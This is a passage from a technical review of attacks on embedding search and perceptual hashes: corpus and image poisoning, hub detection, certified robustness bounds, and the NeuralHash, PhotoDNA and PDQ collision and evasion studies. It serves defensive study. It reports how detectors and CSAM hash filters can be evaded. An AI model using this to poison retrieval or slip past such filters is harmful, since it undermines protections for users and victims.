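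Newer attacks require less knowledge of the model or the queries. *TROPT* (2026) includes an attack on proprietary embedding models that uses only their public interfaces. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes an attack that needs no target queries. Many services split documents into chunks and rerank the results with a second model, so *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) describes passages designed to make sense even when split.

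### Crafted images and sounds

The photo that attracted more than 21,000 captions is an example of the attack by Zhang and colleagues. They changed each pixel of an ordinary photo by at most 16/255 to move the photo's embedding towards the average embedding of 100 captions. In a test of 100 such photos on ImageBind, a photo was on average the top result for 85% of all captions. When the limit was halved to 8/255, the average was 63%.

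Sounds worked less well, with an altered clip as the top result for 52% to 58% of text queries. Image-to-image search was harder still to disrupt. The altered image was the top result for only 4% to 20% of queries, though it was in the top ten for 67% to 91%. This is probably because the other stored images are closer to an image query than to a text query, which makes them harder to outrank. In ImageBind, two random images have an average cosine of 0.292, while a random image and a random caption have one of only 0.014. All these collections held only 200 to 5,000 items. A larger one would contain more close matches, so a single photo would probably attract a smaller share of queries.

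Attackers can also alter a photo to target one subject. In tests on groups of captions with similar meanings, the altered photo was the top result for every caption in the target group but for only 9% of captions overall.

When the attacker lacked the target model's weights, results varied widely. A photo altered using other models succeeded for 76% to 77% of captions when one of those models was closely related to the target, and for at most 0.2% otherwise. An attack that queried the target model 100,000 times succeeded for at most 5%. On an image-search demonstration by the database company Pinecone, whose exact model the attacker did not know, the altered image ranked in the top five for 32% of queries.

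The experiments differ in how much the attacker inserts and knows:

| Experiment | Inserted | Share of the collection | Queries the attacker knows | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 50 texts | 0.002% | training questions | top 20 for 19–99% |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif, one query | 1 text | 0.00001% | the exact query | top result every time |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif, one concept | 10 texts | 0.0001% | half of those on the concept | top 10 for over half, on 6 of 9 models |
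| Ben-Tov and Sharif, all subjects | 100 texts | 0.001% | 25,000 examples | top 10 for 5–20%, on most models |
| Zhang and colleagues, ImageBind | 1 photo | 0.02% | 100 captions | top result for 85% |
| Li and colleagues, full export | vectors | 1% | none | top 10 for 46–94% |

### Filtering suspicious text and vectors

Crafted text often reads like nonsense, so a service can reject passages to which a language model assigns very low probability. This filter removed Ben-Tov and Sharif's standard crafted passages. But when they made the attack favour fluent text, or used only ten crafted tokens, it kept most of its success. Rejecting passages with unusually long embedding vectors worked better. An attack adapted to that filter reached only 9.6% of queries about a concept.

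Neither filter stops direct insertion, where the attacker can attach fluent text to a vector of any length.

### Rescaling similarities to suppress hubs

A service can also reduce the score of any item that is similar to too many queries. Query-bank normalisation keeps a set of typical queries and divides the score of a suspected hub by a number that grows with its similarity to them. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the general-purpose photo was the top result for 85% of captions without this defence and 0% with it. The defence also slightly improved ordinary searches, because it suppressed natural hubs too.

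Photos aimed at a group of similar captions were still the top result for 95% of the captions in that group, because the typical queries included few of them. The service also has to update its calculations after every upload, or it will miss new hubs until the next update. A faster version of the method left the general-purpose photo in the top ten for 45% of captions.

Li and colleagues tested three methods that transform the vectors themselves. The ranges cover HotpotQA, MS MARCO and Natural Questions, with Contriever and a full export:

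| Method | Attacker's share of top-10 results | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 53–77% | not given |
| z-score normalisation | 65–83% | 86–90% |
| subtracting the average vector, then scaling to length 1 | 2–12% | 59–77% |
| noHub | 1–47% | 5–11% |

Z-score normalisation made the attack more successful on all three collections. Subtracting the average removes the shared bias that favours a central direction, but it also loses between a quarter and two fifths of the correct results.

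### Detecting hubs

A detector can run many test queries and flag the items that appear in the results too often. Li and colleagues used a sample of the stored vectors as test queries and removed every vector that appeared more than twice as often as the median, which they calculated only over vectors that appeared at least once. After a full-export attack, this cut the attacker's share from 77% to 7% on HotpotQA and from 53% to 2% on Natural Questions, with recall of about 95%. When the attack used surrogate queries, the attacker's share on HotpotQA fell only from 93% to 92%. Those hubs lie among users' questions, so test queries drawn from documents rarely retrieve them. Real user questions would probably work better as tests, but the study did not try them.

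Cisco's open-source scanner can include real queries in its scans. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Adversarial Hubness Detector* by planting ten hubs in each of two collections of about 5,000 images. The scanner ranked nine of the ten hubs among its ten most suspicious items, and all ten among its top 20. It also checked a million ordinary MS MARCO passages, and none scored as high as the planted hubs. However, those hubs came from the small image collections, which weakens the comparison. The researchers did not test attackers who try to avoid detection.

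Periodic scanning leaves new hubs active until the next scan. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, test each item before it enters the index. Their gate counts how many of 5,571 test queries would return the new item in their top ten results. In a collection of 100,000 documents, the average count is 0.6, and the gate holds back any item with a count of four or more. It caught all the hubs made as free vectors in the main test, and an average of 91% of those made as text. It held back about 1% of ordinary documents and added 3% to the time to store each one.

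The gate also held back 86% of natural hubs, the 1% of documents that appear most often in search results, a higher rate than for less popular documents. Deciding which hubs to admit would require human review or a record of trusted sources.

The two studies disagree about hubs aimed at one subject. Habler and colleagues inserted ten such hubs. A scan across all subjects ranked none of them among its top ten suspects, while a scan limited to the right subject found them all. Pathak and Sharma found no reliable benefit from checking each subject separately. Differences in set-up probably explain much of the disagreement. In Habler and colleagues' Cisco test, 15 broader hubs filled the short list of suspects, whereas Pathak and Sharma's gate uses a fixed threshold instead of a short list. But the gate also missed hubs in a small, isolated subject with few test queries, and with one embedding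 model it caught only 58% of hubs aimed at a subject.

All these detectors rely on an item appearing in the results for many queries. A passage crafted for a single query appears no more often than a genuine answer, so they cannot detect it by counting appearances.

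## Certified limits on how far an input change can alter a match

Adversarial training can fail against a better attack, whereas a certificate holds for every input change below a stated size. For a search service, the certificate has to cover both the network and the index.

### How much movement a search can absorb

Suppose the embedding of an unaltered query lies at distance a from its true match and at distance b from the nearest wrong item. An attacker changes the input by epsilon, which moves the embedding by at most m = K × epsilon. The true match is then at most a + m away, and every wrong item is at least b − m away. With exact search, the true match still comes first if a + m is less than b − m, or

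b > a + 2m.

A (c, r) index needs more room. It returns a point within cr, provided that some stored point lies within r. To keep the true match in range, the operator must set r to a + m. The index may then return anything within c(a + m), so it excludes the wrong item only if b − m is greater than c(a + m), or

b > ca + (c + 1)m.

With a = 0.2, c = 1.5 and m = 0.1, the nearest wrong item must be more than 0.55 away, compared with 0.40 for exact search. If the wrong item is 0.5 away, the embedding separates the items enough for exact search, but the approximate index may still return the wrong one.

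For given distances a and b, the search can withstand a movement of at most (b − ca)/(c + 1). The table uses a = 0.2 and b = 0.55. The last column gives n^rho for a million vectors, where rho = 1/(2c² − 1) is the best exponent for Euclidean distance, and omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| c | Embedding may move by less than | Search steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact scan) | 0.175 | 1,000,000 |
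| 1.25 | 0.133 | 670 |
| 1.5 | 0.100 | 52 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 7 |
| 2.75 | 0 | 3 |

A faster search therefore withstands only smaller changes to the query. At c = 2.75, the index may return the wrong item even for an unaltered query. In practice the tolerance is often even smaller, because an index uses a single radius r for all queries. With r = 0.3, a query that starts 0.28 from its match can move by only 0.02 before the match is out of range.

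Two of the robust indexes avoid this loss. Covering LSH finds every bit string within r, so the service can check all the candidates and return the closest. Fair search returns only points within r. Both therefore need only b > a + 2m, but they slow down when many points lie just outside r.

The argument also assumes that the index is correct for the altered query, which the attacker chooses. A guarantee for fixed queries is enough if the attacker knows only the network's weights. The index needs an adaptive guarantee if the attacker has seen some of the index's answers, and a for-all guarantee if the attacker knows the hash functions. The formula can't be applied to an ordinary proximity graph, which has no guarantee. The slow version of DiskANN has one, but with alpha = 2 the guarantee is only c = 3, which is too loose for this example.

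### Bounding the movement from the network's weights

The simplest way to bound K is layer by layer. A linear layer stretches a vector by at most the largest singular value of its matrix, and the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases the distance between two vectors. Multiplying the layers' constants therefore gives a valid K for the whole network.

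The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far larger than the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. For twenty layers with a constant of 2 each, the product is about a million. If a match is guaranteed to stay the same only when the embedding moves by less than 0.1, this product certifies only input changes smaller than about a ten-millionth.

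A network can instead use layers that preserve lengths, which keeps K at 1 regardless of depth. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, mention orthogonal convolutions as an example but consider such networks hard to train because every layer is strongly constrained. The certified limit depends on the margin relative to K, so a small K is not enough by itself. For example, halving every embedding halves K but also halves a and b, which leaves the limit unchanged.

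Bound propagation calculates how far the output can move for one picture and one budget, instead of looking for a K that holds everywhere. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, not the team behind the HAG attack) gives a small example with three layers that multiply by 2, 3 and 4, with a ReLU after each of the first two. If the input lies between −1 and 2, the first layer's output lies between −2 and 4. The ReLU raises the lower end to 0, the second layer gives a range of 0 to 12, and the third gives 0 to 48. The result takes the place of m in the margin condition.

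These ranges also become too wide, because the calculation treats numbers that depend on the same input as if they were independent. If two neurons both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives −1 to 1. Linear bound propagation reduces this error by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input, so that such terms can cancel, but it takes more computation. Yang and colleagues found that even ordinary adversarial training left these bounds very loose, so they made the bounds part of the training.

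### Averaging the embedding over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a small K for any network, however large, without examining its weights. The service adds random noise to the picture many times, embeds each noisy copy and averages the results:

g(x) = the average of f(x + z),

where f is the original network and z is normally distributed noise with standard deviation sigma in every pixel value. The bound on how far g can move follows in three steps:

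1. The average for x gives most weight to pictures close to x, and the average for an altered picture x′ gives most weight to pictures close to x′. If x and x′ are close compared with sigma, the two averages cover nearly the same pictures with nearly the same weights.
2. The weights that the two averages share cancel when we subtract one average from the other. If x′ is at distance epsilon from x, the share that does not cancel is 2Phi(epsilon/(2 × sigma)) − 1, where Phi is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
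3. Embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the average moves by at most twice that share.

The result is

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ 2 × (2Phi(epsilon/(2 × sigma)) − 1) ≤ 0.80 × epsilon/sigma.

With sigma = 0.25, an input change of length 0.1 moves the averaged embedding by at most 0.32. Wu and colleagues show that nobody can improve this bound without knowing more about the network, because a function that jumps from −1 to 1 reaches it.

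The constant K is about 0.80/sigma, so more noise makes K smaller. But more noise also hides more of the picture, which makes the averaged embeddings of different pictures more alike and shrinks the margin between a and b.

For the distances in the first table, combining the two layers certifies an input change of up to 0.22 × sigma with exact search, which tolerates an embedding movement of up to 0.175. With an approximate index at c = 1.5, the tolerated movement falls to 0.10 and the certified input change falls to 0.13 × sigma, a reduction of over 40%.

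### Certified search with smoothed embeddings

#### RetrievalGuard

Wu and colleagues applied this method to exact nearest-neighbour search. They call a result correct if the nearest stored picture has the same label as the query, even if an attack changes which picture that is. If the nearest wrong picture is farther away than the nearest correct one by a margin d, the result stays correct for every input change shorter than

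2 × sigma × Phi⁻¹(1/2 + d/8).

Since embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, d cannot exceed 2 and the radius cannot exceed 1.35 × sigma.

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise, so Wu and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. For 128-dimensional embeddings and a 1% chance of error, they subtract about 0.07 from the measured margin to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 copies they would subtract 0.68, which is more than most margins. In tests with sigma = 1 on photos from online shops, about 4% of correct results lost their certificate because of this allowance with 100,000 copies, and 14% did with 10,000.

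The proof treats the nearest correct picture as fixed, but the noisy estimates determine which picture that is. Extending the proof to cover every correct picture would close this gap and, with five correct pictures per query, increase the sampling error by only about 7%.

As expected, adding more noise made it possible to certify larger input changes but lowered recall. Training the network on noisy pictures improved the results at every noise level, and embeddings with more dimensions were more robust.

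Processing one picture took about three minutes on a data-centre GPU. The method needs averaged embeddings for the stored pictures as well as the query, so preparing a million pictures at that rate would take nearly six years on one GPU. A live service also can't determine which stored pictures are correct, so it can only certify that every picture within the radius of the query would lead to the same label.

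#### Nearest class prototypes

Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, arrived at the same constant for a smaller search problem. Their system averages the embeddings of one or five example pictures per class into a prototype, and gives a new picture the label of the nearest prototype.

Measuring the distance from the embedding to the boundary halfway between two prototypes can certify a larger embedding change than the half-margin rule. For example, if the prototypes are 0.2 and 0.55 from the embedding, in directions at right angles to each other, the boundary is 0.22 away. The half-margin rule certifies only 0.175, half the difference between the two distances.

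However, their certificate checks only the two nearest prototypes, which is not enough with more than two classes. Suppose the embedding is at 0 on a line and the prototypes are at 0.50, 0.55 and −0.60. The boundary between the two nearest is at 0.525, but a move of just over 0.05 in the other direction makes the third prototype the nearest. A valid certificate has to use the smallest distance to the boundary with any wrong prototype. The formula also wrongly squares a denominator, in both the theorem and the published algorithm, which overstates the distance to the boundary whenever the two prototypes are less than 1 apart.

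The computation was much faster than RetrievalGuard's, partly because the network had only four convolutional layers. Certifying a picture took an average of 0.04 seconds with 1,000 noisy copies and 4.7 seconds with 100,000. The system gave no answer for 1% to 4% of pictures because it could not determine which prototype was nearest, even after adding more copies.

#### Image-text search with CLIP

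Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, extended smoothing to CLIP and two similar models, EVA-CLIP and SigLIP 2. They left the original networks unchanged and trained two small additions, one that removes noise from the picture and one that corrects the embedding.

Their bound depends on how stable a picture's embedding is under noise. Let s be the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the noisy copies and that of the clean picture. After an input change of length epsilon, the cosine between the averaged embedding and the clean one is at least

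2Phi(Phi⁻¹((1 + s)/2) − epsilon/sigma) − 1.

For s = 0.92, sigma = 0.25 and epsilon = 0.125, this guarantees a cosine of about 0.79. That guarantee is little help in caption search, where many captions are similar. Suppose a photo has a cosine of 0.31 with its own caption and 0.28 with the runner-up, and the two captions have a cosine of 0.80 with each other. The right caption is then guaranteed to stay ahead only if the photo's new embedding has a cosine of at least 0.9989 with the original, which allows a turn of less than 3 degrees.

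Xia and colleagues report the following shares of MS-COCO photos with a correct and certified top caption, for sigma = 0.25:

| Model | Original network, no attack | Smoothed, radius 0 | Radius 0.125 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56.1% | 45.2% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 9.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 67.7% | 60.1% | 27.3% | 20.6% | 16.0% |

The figures for the larger radii look too high. By the paper's formulas, a certificate at radius 0.5 requires s to be at least 0.95 even with the widest possible margin, and about 0.9997 if the embedding must keep a cosine of 0.9. In the paper's test of CLIP on 2,500 ImageNet pictures at the same noise level, practically none had an s above 0.993. For the reported figures to be right, the MS-COCO photos would have to be far more stable under noise than the ImageNet ones, and Xia and colleagues give no reason to expect this. They also estimate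 s from 10,000 noisy copies without stating a margin of error, so the figures are estimates of certified accuracy rather than certificates with a known failure probability.

Embeddings from the protected networks withstood larger changes in white-box attacks than the proofs cover. With sigma = 0.5, the proof guarantees that CLIP's embedding keeps a cosine above 0.5 for 37% of pictures when the change has a length of 0.5. At a length of 2, the stronger of two attacks failed to push the cosine below 0.5 for 98% of pictures, but at a length of 8 it failed for only 5%. The true limit lies between the length the proof covers and the length at which an attack succeeds.

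Everyday use can require far fewer noisy copies than certification. In a captioning system built on such an encoder, eight copies raised the time per picture from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds, and 64 raised it to about 4 seconds. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives how the certified radius depends on the number of copies and finds that a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number can be enough with little loss. This result applies to systems that choose a label by vote, so it does not carry over directly to averaged embeddings.

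### Certified perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a short code that services use to recognise copies of known pictures. A picture matches if its code is close enough to a stored code, so a certificate against evasion only has to show that the altered picture's code stays within the match threshold.

Yang and colleagues trained new networks to imitate two existing hashes, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ. The training loss includes the largest hash error that bound propagation allows for changes within the pixel budget, and a penalty if the hashes of two different pictures could fall within the match threshold.

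For MS-COCO pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the table shows the share with a certificate that no change within the budget can prevent a match with the original:

| Training | Budget 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 97.4% | 0% | 0% |
| adversarial, 8/255 | 99.96% | 40.7% | 0.01% |
| certified, 1/255 | 100% | 93.9% | 79.5% |
| certified, 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The low figures for adversarial training mean only that the bounds are too loose to rule out attacks, which may succeed less often than the figures suggest. Certified training took about 6 hours on one GPU, compared with 1.2 hours for ordinary training and 6.5 for adversarial training. Hashing an input afterwards takes no more computation than with an ordinary network of the same size, a big advantage over smoothing.

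The paper's introduction also includes a certified "no-collision" rate of 95%, from a different experiment with a four-layer network on handwritten digits. This rate does not rule out false matches, because the test checks that no picture can match both of two given pictures, and an attacker who alters one picture to match the other doesn't need the altered picture to still match its original. When Yang and colleagues attacked the MS-COCO network directly with larger changes, they produced false matches for 19% of pictures, compared with 90% for the ordinary network.

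#### Voting on noisy comparisons

Sun and colleagues present a defence called DualShield that works with existing hashes and needs no retraining. It adds noise to both the reference and the query, compares their hashes, repeats this thousands of times and takes a majority vote. If the comparisons report a match with probability at least p, the vote cannot change for any alteration of the query shorter than

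sigma × Phi⁻¹(p).

With sigma = 0.1, the average certified radius was 0.299 for eight different hashes, and exactly 0.2993 for seven of them. This is the maximum radius the test could give, because even if all 5,000 comparisons agree, the strongest conclusion at 99.9% confidence is that p is at least 0.9986. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the maximum radius only to about 0.36.

Voting alone gave an average radius of 0.252. The rest came from altering each reference picture before publication, by up to 16/255 per pixel value, to move it away from the match threshold. A photo site can do this with new uploads, but the operator of a filter cannot alter harmful pictures that are already in circulation. Together, the two measures reduced the average success rate of white-box attacks from 98.6% to 11.8%. These attacks changed the pictures by 130 to 600 times the certified radius, so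 the proof does not explain this improvement.

A certificate should come with a false-match rate, because a hash that is the same for every picture resists any input change but cannot tell pictures apart. In the same tests, the version of CertPHash that imitates PDQ matched 100% of unrelated pairs, both before and after the defence. The PhotoDNA version matched 5.9%, which would mean about 59,000 false matches for every upload to a service with a million references. Sun and colleagues used one match threshold for all eight hashes, so a threshold suited to each network might do better.

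DualShield certifies the comparison of two given pictures. The service still has to find the right reference, either by comparing the query with every reference or by using an index that meets the conditions above.

### Certificates for text

All of these systems certify changes to images. Certificates for text randomise the words themselves, because Gaussian noise cannot be added to a word. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) cites two examples, *SAFER* and a method based on random masking.

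The argument for smoothed embeddings also applies to masking. Suppose the service makes many copies of a text, keeps a few random words in each, masks the rest and averages the embeddings. If an attacker replaces one word, only the copies that kept that word change, and each of their embeddings moves by at most 2. If the text has 40 words and each copy keeps four, a tenth of the copies change, so the average moves by at most 0.2.

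That exceeds the movement of 0.175 that exact search could tolerate in the example. Keeping two words would reduce the movement to 0.1, but two words out of 40 are rarely enough to find the right document. The method may suit tasks with a few broad categories better than search among millions of similar passages.

### Edits and attackers outside the certificates

The certified changes are much smaller than ordinary edits. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of one brightness step in every value of a 512 × 512 colour picture has a length of about 3.5, more than ten times DualShield's radius of 0.3. An unnoticeable sideways shift of one pixel in a 224 × 224 picture has a length of about 12 if neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.03.

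Cropping and rotation therefore need separate tests, and a defence can make them more harmful. DualShield raised the share of mildly edited copies that the copy-detection network SSCD missed from 0.5% to 23.6%, mainly because of crops and rotations. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead certifies changes in meaning, which it represents as movements within a limited part of the embedding space. Such a proof covers a real edit only if the edit moves the embedding in that way.

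A certificate for one measure of change also covers very little under another. CertPHash's certificate covers changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. On a 64 × 64 picture, a change spread evenly over all pixel values can reach a Euclidean length of 3.5 within that limit, but a change to a single pixel value exceeds the limit at a length of about 0.03.

Certificates based on smoothing can also be wrong. With a 1% chance of error for each picture, up to 10,000 of a million certificates may be invalid. If the index can also fail, its failure probability must be added. The proofs apply to an exact average or vote, but a live service estimates these from a limited number of noisy copies, so a query close to the boundary can still get a different answer. The service should draw fresh noise for each query, as DualShield does, because an attacker who knew the noise in advance could look for a picture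 on which that sample fails.

Inserted items need a different argument because the margin condition assumes that the stored vectors stay fixed. A single upload close to the query can reduce b almost to zero, however small K is. The Lipschitz bound limits how far a small change can move a given photo's embedding, but an uploader can start from any photo and change it as much as they like. Exact search still guarantees that m inserted items push at most m of the original results out of the top k. If a service shows ten results, at least seven of them remain after three insertions, but ten insertions may replace them all.

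## Tests on image-matching systems in use

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to find known child sexual abuse images among photos people upload to iCloud. The plan relied on NeuralHash, which applies locality-sensitive hashing to a learned embedding. Within two weeks, outsiders had a working copy and could test the network Apple had shipped.

### How NeuralHash works

*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that hashes a picture in two steps. A network with 1.8 million parameters turns a 360 × 360 pixel picture into an embedding of 128 numbers. Charikar's sign hash then reduces the embedding to 96 bits, one for each of 96 random directions in a fixed matrix. Searching for identical hashes is therefore equivalent to using an LSH index with a single table and a 96-bit key. Two embeddings at angle theta share the whole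 key with probability (1 − theta/pi)^96, which is 59% at 1 degree, 7% at 5 degrees and one in 2^96 at 90 degrees. The long key should make accidental matches extremely rare, but two copies of a picture are likely to match only if the network keeps their embeddings within about a degree of each other.

Apple (2021) described the rest of the system in a security review. Each device would compare the hash of each uploaded photo with an encrypted database and attach the encrypted result to the photo. Apple's servers could read the results only after an account had passed a threshold, initially 30 matches. The servers would then check small versions of the matching photos with a second, independent hash, and staff would look at those that still matched before reporting anyone.

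In Apple's own test, 100 million ordinary photos produced three false matches. Apple assumed a rate about 33 times higher, one in a million, and set the threshold at 30 matches so that any given account had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrongly flagged. At the assumed rate, and if false matches are independent, that bound holds for libraries of up to about 5.8 million photos. But the calculation covers only accidental matches, and someone who can deliberately make one matching picture can make enough to reach the threshold.

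### Why every attacker had white-box access

The network, the matrix and the matching code came with the operating system on every device. Apple wanted security researchers to inspect the code and check that it searched only for the listed images. However, anyone who can inspect a network can also compute its gradients, so every attacker had white-box access to the network and the hash functions. This ruled out any defence that depends on keeping them secret.

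Attackers still could not read the database, and the device never learned whether a photo had matched. This secrecy protects better against false matches than against missed ones. An attacker needs the hash of a picture in the database to make an innocent picture match, but can hide a listed picture just by changing that picture's own hash, which any device can compute.

### From announcement to cancellation

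Apple published its plan on 5 August 2021, as New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) records. On 18 August, a GitHub user called AsuharietYgvar published details of the extracted NeuralHash algorithm. Hours later, someone else produced two different images with the same hash, according to press reports quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021). Schneier on Security's *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) reported the same day that NeuralHash was already in iOS 14.3, and that early tests found it tolerated resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation.

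Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* credits the first colliding pair to Cory Cornelius and argues that the collision changed little because it was no surprise. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020), in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, had already shown that a white-box attacker can create exact matches for nearly every pair of images and every type of hash they tested.

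Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one. It also said that the second hash on its servers, which was not public, would reject pictures altered to fool NeuralHash. Brad Dwyer of the computer-vision company Roboflow tested this idea and found that CLIP easily told the two published images apart, according to 9to5Mac. A second hash can remove false matches this way, but it cannot recover missed ones, because it checks only photos the first hash has flagged. A day later, Roboflow reported two pairs of different, unaltered pictures in ImageNet with identical NeuralHashes.

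Apple postponed the plan after strong criticism, then cancelled it in December 2022, but NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) reported that Apple had replaced the network on Macs around the end of 2023 and had not said what it is for.

### Attacks on the extracted network

Struppek and colleagues extracted the network from a Mac and rebuilt it. The rebuilt network's hashes differed in only one bit from those of a separately extracted copy across 100,000 pictures, so their results apply to the network that Apple shipped in 2021. They measured image quality with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures.

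| Aim of the attack | Success | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Give a picture the same hash as a listed one | 90.8% | 0.965 |
| Change at least one bit, altering any pixels | 100% | 0.9999 |
| Change at least one bit, altering only edges | 99.95% | 0.9996 |
| Change at least one bit, altering few pixels | 98.2% | 0.9989 |
| Change more than half of the bits | 100% | 0.96 |

#### False matches

The first row comes from a test on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, with 20,580 dog photos used in place of the secret database. For each picture, the attack targeted the dog photo with the closest hash. If hash bits were independent and random, the closest of 20,580 hashes would differ from the picture's hash in about 29 bits, compared with 48 for a randomly chosen one. Matching one particular hash would therefore probably be harder than matching the closest.

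The changes were also larger than in most hashing experiments. The largest change to any pixel value averaged at least 40 brightness steps, five times the usual limit of eight. Most of the altered pictures had patches of colour, sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

#### Missed matches

Making the system miss a match was much easier. The version of the attack that altered as few pixels as possible changed about 22 of the picture's 129,600 pixels on average. Changing one bit of the hash causes a miss only if the system requires identical hashes, but the last row of the table shows that accepting a few different bits would not have stopped a white-box attacker.

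Ordinary edits also changed the hash. In a test on 1.28 million pictures, moderate compression changed about 2% of the bits, a one-degree rotation changed more than 5%, and mirroring changed 29%. Under the bit-flip formula, these changes correspond to turning the embedding by about 4, 9 and 52 degrees. The number of changed bits grew almost in proportion to the amount cropped, although Apple's review says that NeuralHash should recognise a picture after resizing, cropping or conversion to another format.

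#### What a hash reveals

Struppek and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess a picture's subject from its hash alone. With 1,000 possible subjects, it was right 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. With 85 broader categories, it was right 8.8% of the time, compared with 1.2%. A single guess is unreliable, but thousands of hashes from one person could reveal what kinds of photos they keep. Apple's design would have kept the hashes of non-matching photos unreadable to its servers, so this risk applies mainly to systems that send plain hashes to a provider.

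#### Attacks without the network's weights

In *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, Bhatia and Meng (2022) found that NeuralHash is approximately linear, meaning that its outputs respond to changes in the picture in a simple, predictable way. They used this to develop black-box attacks that avoid detection, create near-matches and extract information about the pictures. Black-box attacks don't require access to the network's internals, so hiding the network would not have prevented them.

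### Unaltered photos with the same hash

Clearly different photos can have identical NeuralHashes even without an attacker. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces and found 12 such pairs. The first appeared after about 70,000 photos, whereas it would be expected after about 280 trillion if the hash's 96 bits were independent and evenly balanced. An equally large set of pictures without people produced no such pairs.

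The photos form about 20.5 billion pairs, so one pair in 1.7 billion matched. Charikar's formula gives this rate for embeddings 36 degrees apart, which suggests that the network's embeddings of faces are much closer together than those of unrelated pictures. In support of this explanation, 30 of the 96 bits had the same value in more than 65% of face photos, and many bits tended to change together. Blurring made the problem worse, and strongly blurred photos formed 270 matching groups.

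If the database held a million pictures of faces and a user uploaded only photos of faces, these results suggest that about 0.06% of the photos would match by accident. A library of 10,000 photos would contain about six false matches, and the chance of reaching Apple's threshold of 30 would be around one in a trillion. With 50,000 photos, the chance would be close to 50%. One person's photos also tend to resemble each other, so false matches could come in clusters and reach the threshold sooner.

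Real libraries contain many other subjects, and the rate in Apple's test was about 20,000 times lower. Apple's review does not include the size of the database or the number of test photos that showed faces, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap these factors explain. In a small test, Sun and colleagues measured a false-match rate of 0% for NeuralHash, both with and without their DualShield defence, but a rate that rounds to 0% in a test of that size could still be far too high for a database with millions of entries.

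Apple told Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel that it had reproduced all their results and was looking for solutions. The 2023 network gave the same number of false matches on unblurred faces and more on blurred ones.

### Hand-designed hashes

The hashes that services use most are older and involve no trained network. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009, and Facebook published PDQ in 2019. PhotoDNA shrinks a picture to a small greyscale version, divides it into 36 overlapping cells and adds up the brightness differences in four directions within each cell, which gives 144 numbers. PDQ also starts from a small greyscale version, but it measures 256 coarse patterns of light and dark and records whether each is stronger than the median.

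Microsoft has kept PhotoDNA's exact design secret, but copies of the software have leaked. In *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), Prokos, Fendley and colleagues used a leaked copy to alter pictures until PhotoDNA matched them to unrelated ones. They also attacked PDQ, another image hash. They had to estimate the gradients by trial and error, because neither hash provides them directly as a neural network does. On 30 pairs of pictures, their best version succeeded for 90% with PhotoDNA and 100% with PDQ, taking three to four hours per attack.

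The PDQ result depends on a loose limit for what counts as a match. Prokos and colleagues counted two pictures as a match if at most 90 of the 256 bits in their hashes differed, a limit they chose because no two of 157 test pictures were that close. No service could use this limit on a larger collection, because it would flag far too many ordinary pictures. The attack could also produce identical PDQ hashes, but only by adding heavy visible noise.

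Missed matches were easier to cause for these hashes too. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2022) tested PDQ and four simpler hashes against a black-box attacker who can compute as many hashes as needed. The attack succeeded for more than 99.9% of pictures. Its changes varied from run to run, so adding the altered copies to the database would not stop new ones. Imperial College London's *Deep perceptual hashing is not robust* extends this result to hashes from trained networks such as NeuralHash.

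By contrast, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash resist black-box attacks under realistic constraints. The disagreement is largely about what an attacker can do. Unlimited hash computations are realistic when the software runs on the attacker's own device, but much less so when it runs only on a provider's servers.

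PhotoDNA has since lost much of the protection that secrecy gave it. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gives a mathematical description of a function that matched PhotoDNA's outputs on a large set of test images. The function turns out to have usable gradients. The paper's attacks cause false matches and missed matches in seconds or minutes on a laptop, with success rates at or near 100%. They can also recover rough shapes in an image from its hash, although PhotoDNA's designer had called the hash irreversible.

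### Raising the match threshold

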